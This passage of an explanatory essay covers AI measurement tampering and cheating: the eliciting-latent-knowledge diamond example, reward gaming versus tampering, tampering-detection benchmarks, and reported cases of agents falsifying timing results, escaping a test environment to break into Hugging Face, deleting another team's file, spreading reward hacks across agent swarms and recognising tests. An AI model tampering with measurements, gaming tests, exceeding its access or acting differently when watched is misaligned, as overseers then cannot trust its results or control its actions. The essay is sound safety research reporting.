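More cameras make this less likely, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. An example with invented numbers helps to explain why. Suppose the best honest plan keeps the diamond safe 95 percent of the time and the sensors are accurate unless something interferes with them. Another plan loses the diamond but fools each sensor with probability p. If the sensors fail independently, it fools all n of them with probability pⁿ. A system that picks the plan most likely to produce good readings will choose the honest one only if pⁿ is below 0.95.

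| Chance of fooling each sensor (p) | Sensors needed to make the honest plan look better |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 99% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 52 |
| 99.99% | 513 |

One good sensor is enough to check a system that is bad at fooling sensors. But each time the system's chance of failing to fool a sensor falls by a factor of ten, people need up to ten times as many sensors to catch it. If the sensors share a weakness, a system that fools one is more likely to fool the others, and even hundreds of sensors may be too few.

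More cameras may well work in practice, but that depends on how capable the system is, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. They also thought it unnecessarily dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

Their alternative was to ask the system whether the picture is accurate. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a compromised camera will show must in some sense contain the information that the camera is compromised. Developers could therefore train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions using that information. They would train it on simple cases where people know the right answer and hope it would also answer honestly in complicated ones.

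Two different reporters would pass this training. One states in plain language what the predictor has worked out. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the video misleads everyone watching.

### A proof about honest answers

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the problem was still open in 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a limit on one way of solving it. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable, whereas an evaluation simulator gives the answer its assessor would consider most probable.

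Suppose developers train a system on 1,000 questions and an assessor marks the answers. If the assessor is always right, a very capable honest system and an evaluation simulator both score 1,000, so developers can't use the marks to tell them apart. If the assessor makes predictable mistakes on 20 questions, the honest system scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

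The theorem applies even when the assessor marks every training question correctly. If the assessor would make mistakes on some questions outside the training set, no method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

The theorem shows that high marks can't prove a system honest, but not that systems with high marks are usually dishonest. Its proof assumes that the training method doesn't favour any system over another that performs equally well. Real methods may favour simpler systems, for example, and the honest one might be simpler. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback.

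### Gaming a score and tampering with it

A system can earn an undeserved score without interfering with the measurement. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish gaming a badly chosen reward from tampering with the process that delivers it. In their running example, a system moves objects around a grid and its score is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The table adapts this example and adds human counterparts:

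| Behaviour | In the diamond game | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | The rule counts glass as diamonds, and the system collects glass | Volkswagen's cars cleaned their exhaust only during the test |
| Tampering with the input | The system puts a picture of diamonds in front of the camera | Officials in Xi'an put cotton in the air samplers |
| Tampering with the scoring rule | The system changes the rule so that rocks count as diamonds | A city secretly raises the pollution cut-off for a blue-sky day (invented) |

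The boundary between gaming and tampering isn't sharp, and Everitt and colleagues regard tampering with the input as a special kind of gaming. But the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A better scoring rule can stop a system from collecting glass, just as road tests made it harder to sell cars that were clean only in the laboratory, but a better rule won't help much if the system can rewrite it.

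Everitt and colleagues also define a system as having an incentive to tamper if it can change the measuring process in a way that increases the reward it receives. They draw the possible influences as arrows in a diagram. If no chain of arrows leads from the system's actions to a sensor, the system has no incentive to interfere with that sensor, however capable it is. If there is a chain, an incentive is possible but not certain. A single connection that the designers left out of the diagram can invalidate the conclusion.

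### Detecting false readings

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four datasets for testing whether software can detect tampering. Each example includes several measurements of a single outcome. In the simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the harder ones, all the measurements sometimes indicate a good outcome when the outcome was bad. A detector trains on the measurements from both groups, without labels showing which of the harder examples have false measurements. A human overseer would be in much the same position when an AI system moved from simple plans to complicated ones.

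The first collection represents the vault as short computer programs, in which a "robber" and a "protector" change what the vault contains. Its training set has 5,000 simple examples and 20,000 harder ones. In 40 percent of the harder examples, the measurements are all good and the diamond is there, while in another 10 percent the measurements are all good but the diamond is gone.

| Collection | What the detector has to find out | Measurements | Result |
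|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it really make the money? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | Three features of the edited text | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
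| Computer functions | Does the function work? | 5 to 10 test cases | No method beat the simple ones |

Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a false one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Their benchmark for a good result was a detector trained with the true answers. The paper is inconsistent about the vault programs. In one passage no method comes close to this benchmark, but in the summary four do.

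The method that did best on the stories relies on measurements that disagree. If tampering sometimes fails, some readings will be good and others bad, and the detector can learn from these cases what tampering looks like. Disagreement with neighbouring stations similarly exposed the cotton in Xi'an. The detector also applies what it learns to examples where all the readings agree. However, it needs failed attempts to learn from, and a system that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would not produce any.

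All the tampering in these examples came from the researchers or from text they had a language model write. No system in the experiment learned to avoid the detector, so the results probably overstate how well these methods would work against a system that had learned to do so.

### Cheating by current models

Researchers now have real examples of AI models cheating. In 2025 the research organisation METR asked AI models to make a program faster and found that they sometimes falsified the timing result instead. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own over many steps, left a controlled test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

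Most public safety data about AI models come from the developers' own tests, so outside tests are a useful check on self-reported figures. The security startup Gray Swan publishes such tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Some of the results, including four that InternetUA reported, are:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
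|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. A model that cheated in only one of five runs of a single scenario would average 0.8 percent. Chance may therefore explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, but it can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

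These figures cover more than measurement tampering. Gray Swan also counts a model as cheating if it reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose or oversteps the model's authority. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, such a model given 10,000 similar tasks a day by a company would cheat on about 80 of them.

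### Counting the cheats

Cheating is hard to count because a successful cheat looks like a legitimate success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI model to search records of cybersecurity tests for forbidden actions. AISI checked this monitor against cheats people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's totals as lower bounds. An AI monitor may also share blind spots with the model it is monitoring. The American standards agency NIST had people confirm each successful cheat its search tool found. Like the UN's review of methane alerts, this human review can't catch what the tool missed.

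*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that software can reliably tell when a model uses one. As in a controlled release of methane, the testers know the right answer in advance. The benchmark doesn't count cheating by any other means.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see what their teammates had done. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Rejection did little to prevent cheating, as 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44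 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

A model's cheating rate when it works alone may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. Vaid's results also weaken the hope that catching early attempts will be enough, although the agents only saw that the reviewer had rejected a cheat, whereas Christiano had in mind training that penalises cheating.

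All these experiments concern software tasks or text. A model that can edit a timing program can't necessarily tamper with a thermometer or a laboratory balance. But many physical instruments store their readings on computers, where an AI system with enough access could change them.

### Models that suspect a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening, based on its tests of models before release. Tests are also less informative if a model can recognise them, because it could behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Volkswagen's software did this by changing how the engine ran during emissions tests, but a model's suspicion alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed. To find out, researchers would have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in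 ordinary use, as the West Virginia team did with the cars by driving them on the road.

### Sensors out of reach and better training

The analysis by Everitt and colleagues supports measuring an AI system's work with something the system can't influence. Developers can run the scoring program on a separate computer, or have a person check the finished product with their own instruments. In Christiano's story, this safeguard disappears because AI systems come to build and maintain all the sensors, so it would make sense to keep some sensors that AI systems neither design nor run. The Hugging Face break-in shows that developers can be wrong about what their systems can access.

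Developers can also keep a sensor's readings out of training, so that the system never earns a reward for making that sensor look good. *some hacky elk ideas*, an online post, suggests that this would work best if the hidden sensor recorded a different kind of data, so that fooling the other sensors didn't help fool it. For example, a scale under the diamond would be better than another camera. The protection weakens if developers choose between systems by the hidden sensor's readings, because they are then selecting for good readings on that sensor too.

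Reward design can also discourage tampering. If a system needs the same camera to do its job, blinding the camera makes it worse at that job. Everitt and colleagues also discuss basing the reward on what the system believes about the world instead of on the raw reading. A system that covered its camera with a picture of diamonds would still have information that there were no diamonds behind it, so the picture would not increase its reward. But the developers would have to interpret the system's beliefs correctly, which is close to the unsolved problem of building an honest reporter.

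Training already seems to reduce cheating. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so low rates are evidently achievable. The two Gemini 4 models in the table cheated much less than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although they may differ from it in size and purpose as well as training. Reducing cheating may also have wider benefits. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

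Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private, so developers can't simply train their models on them. A low score is better evidence than it would be on a published test, but it still can't show whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers recognise. Unannounced checks on finished work would provide better evidence, like the checks Olken's engineers made by drilling into Indonesian roads.
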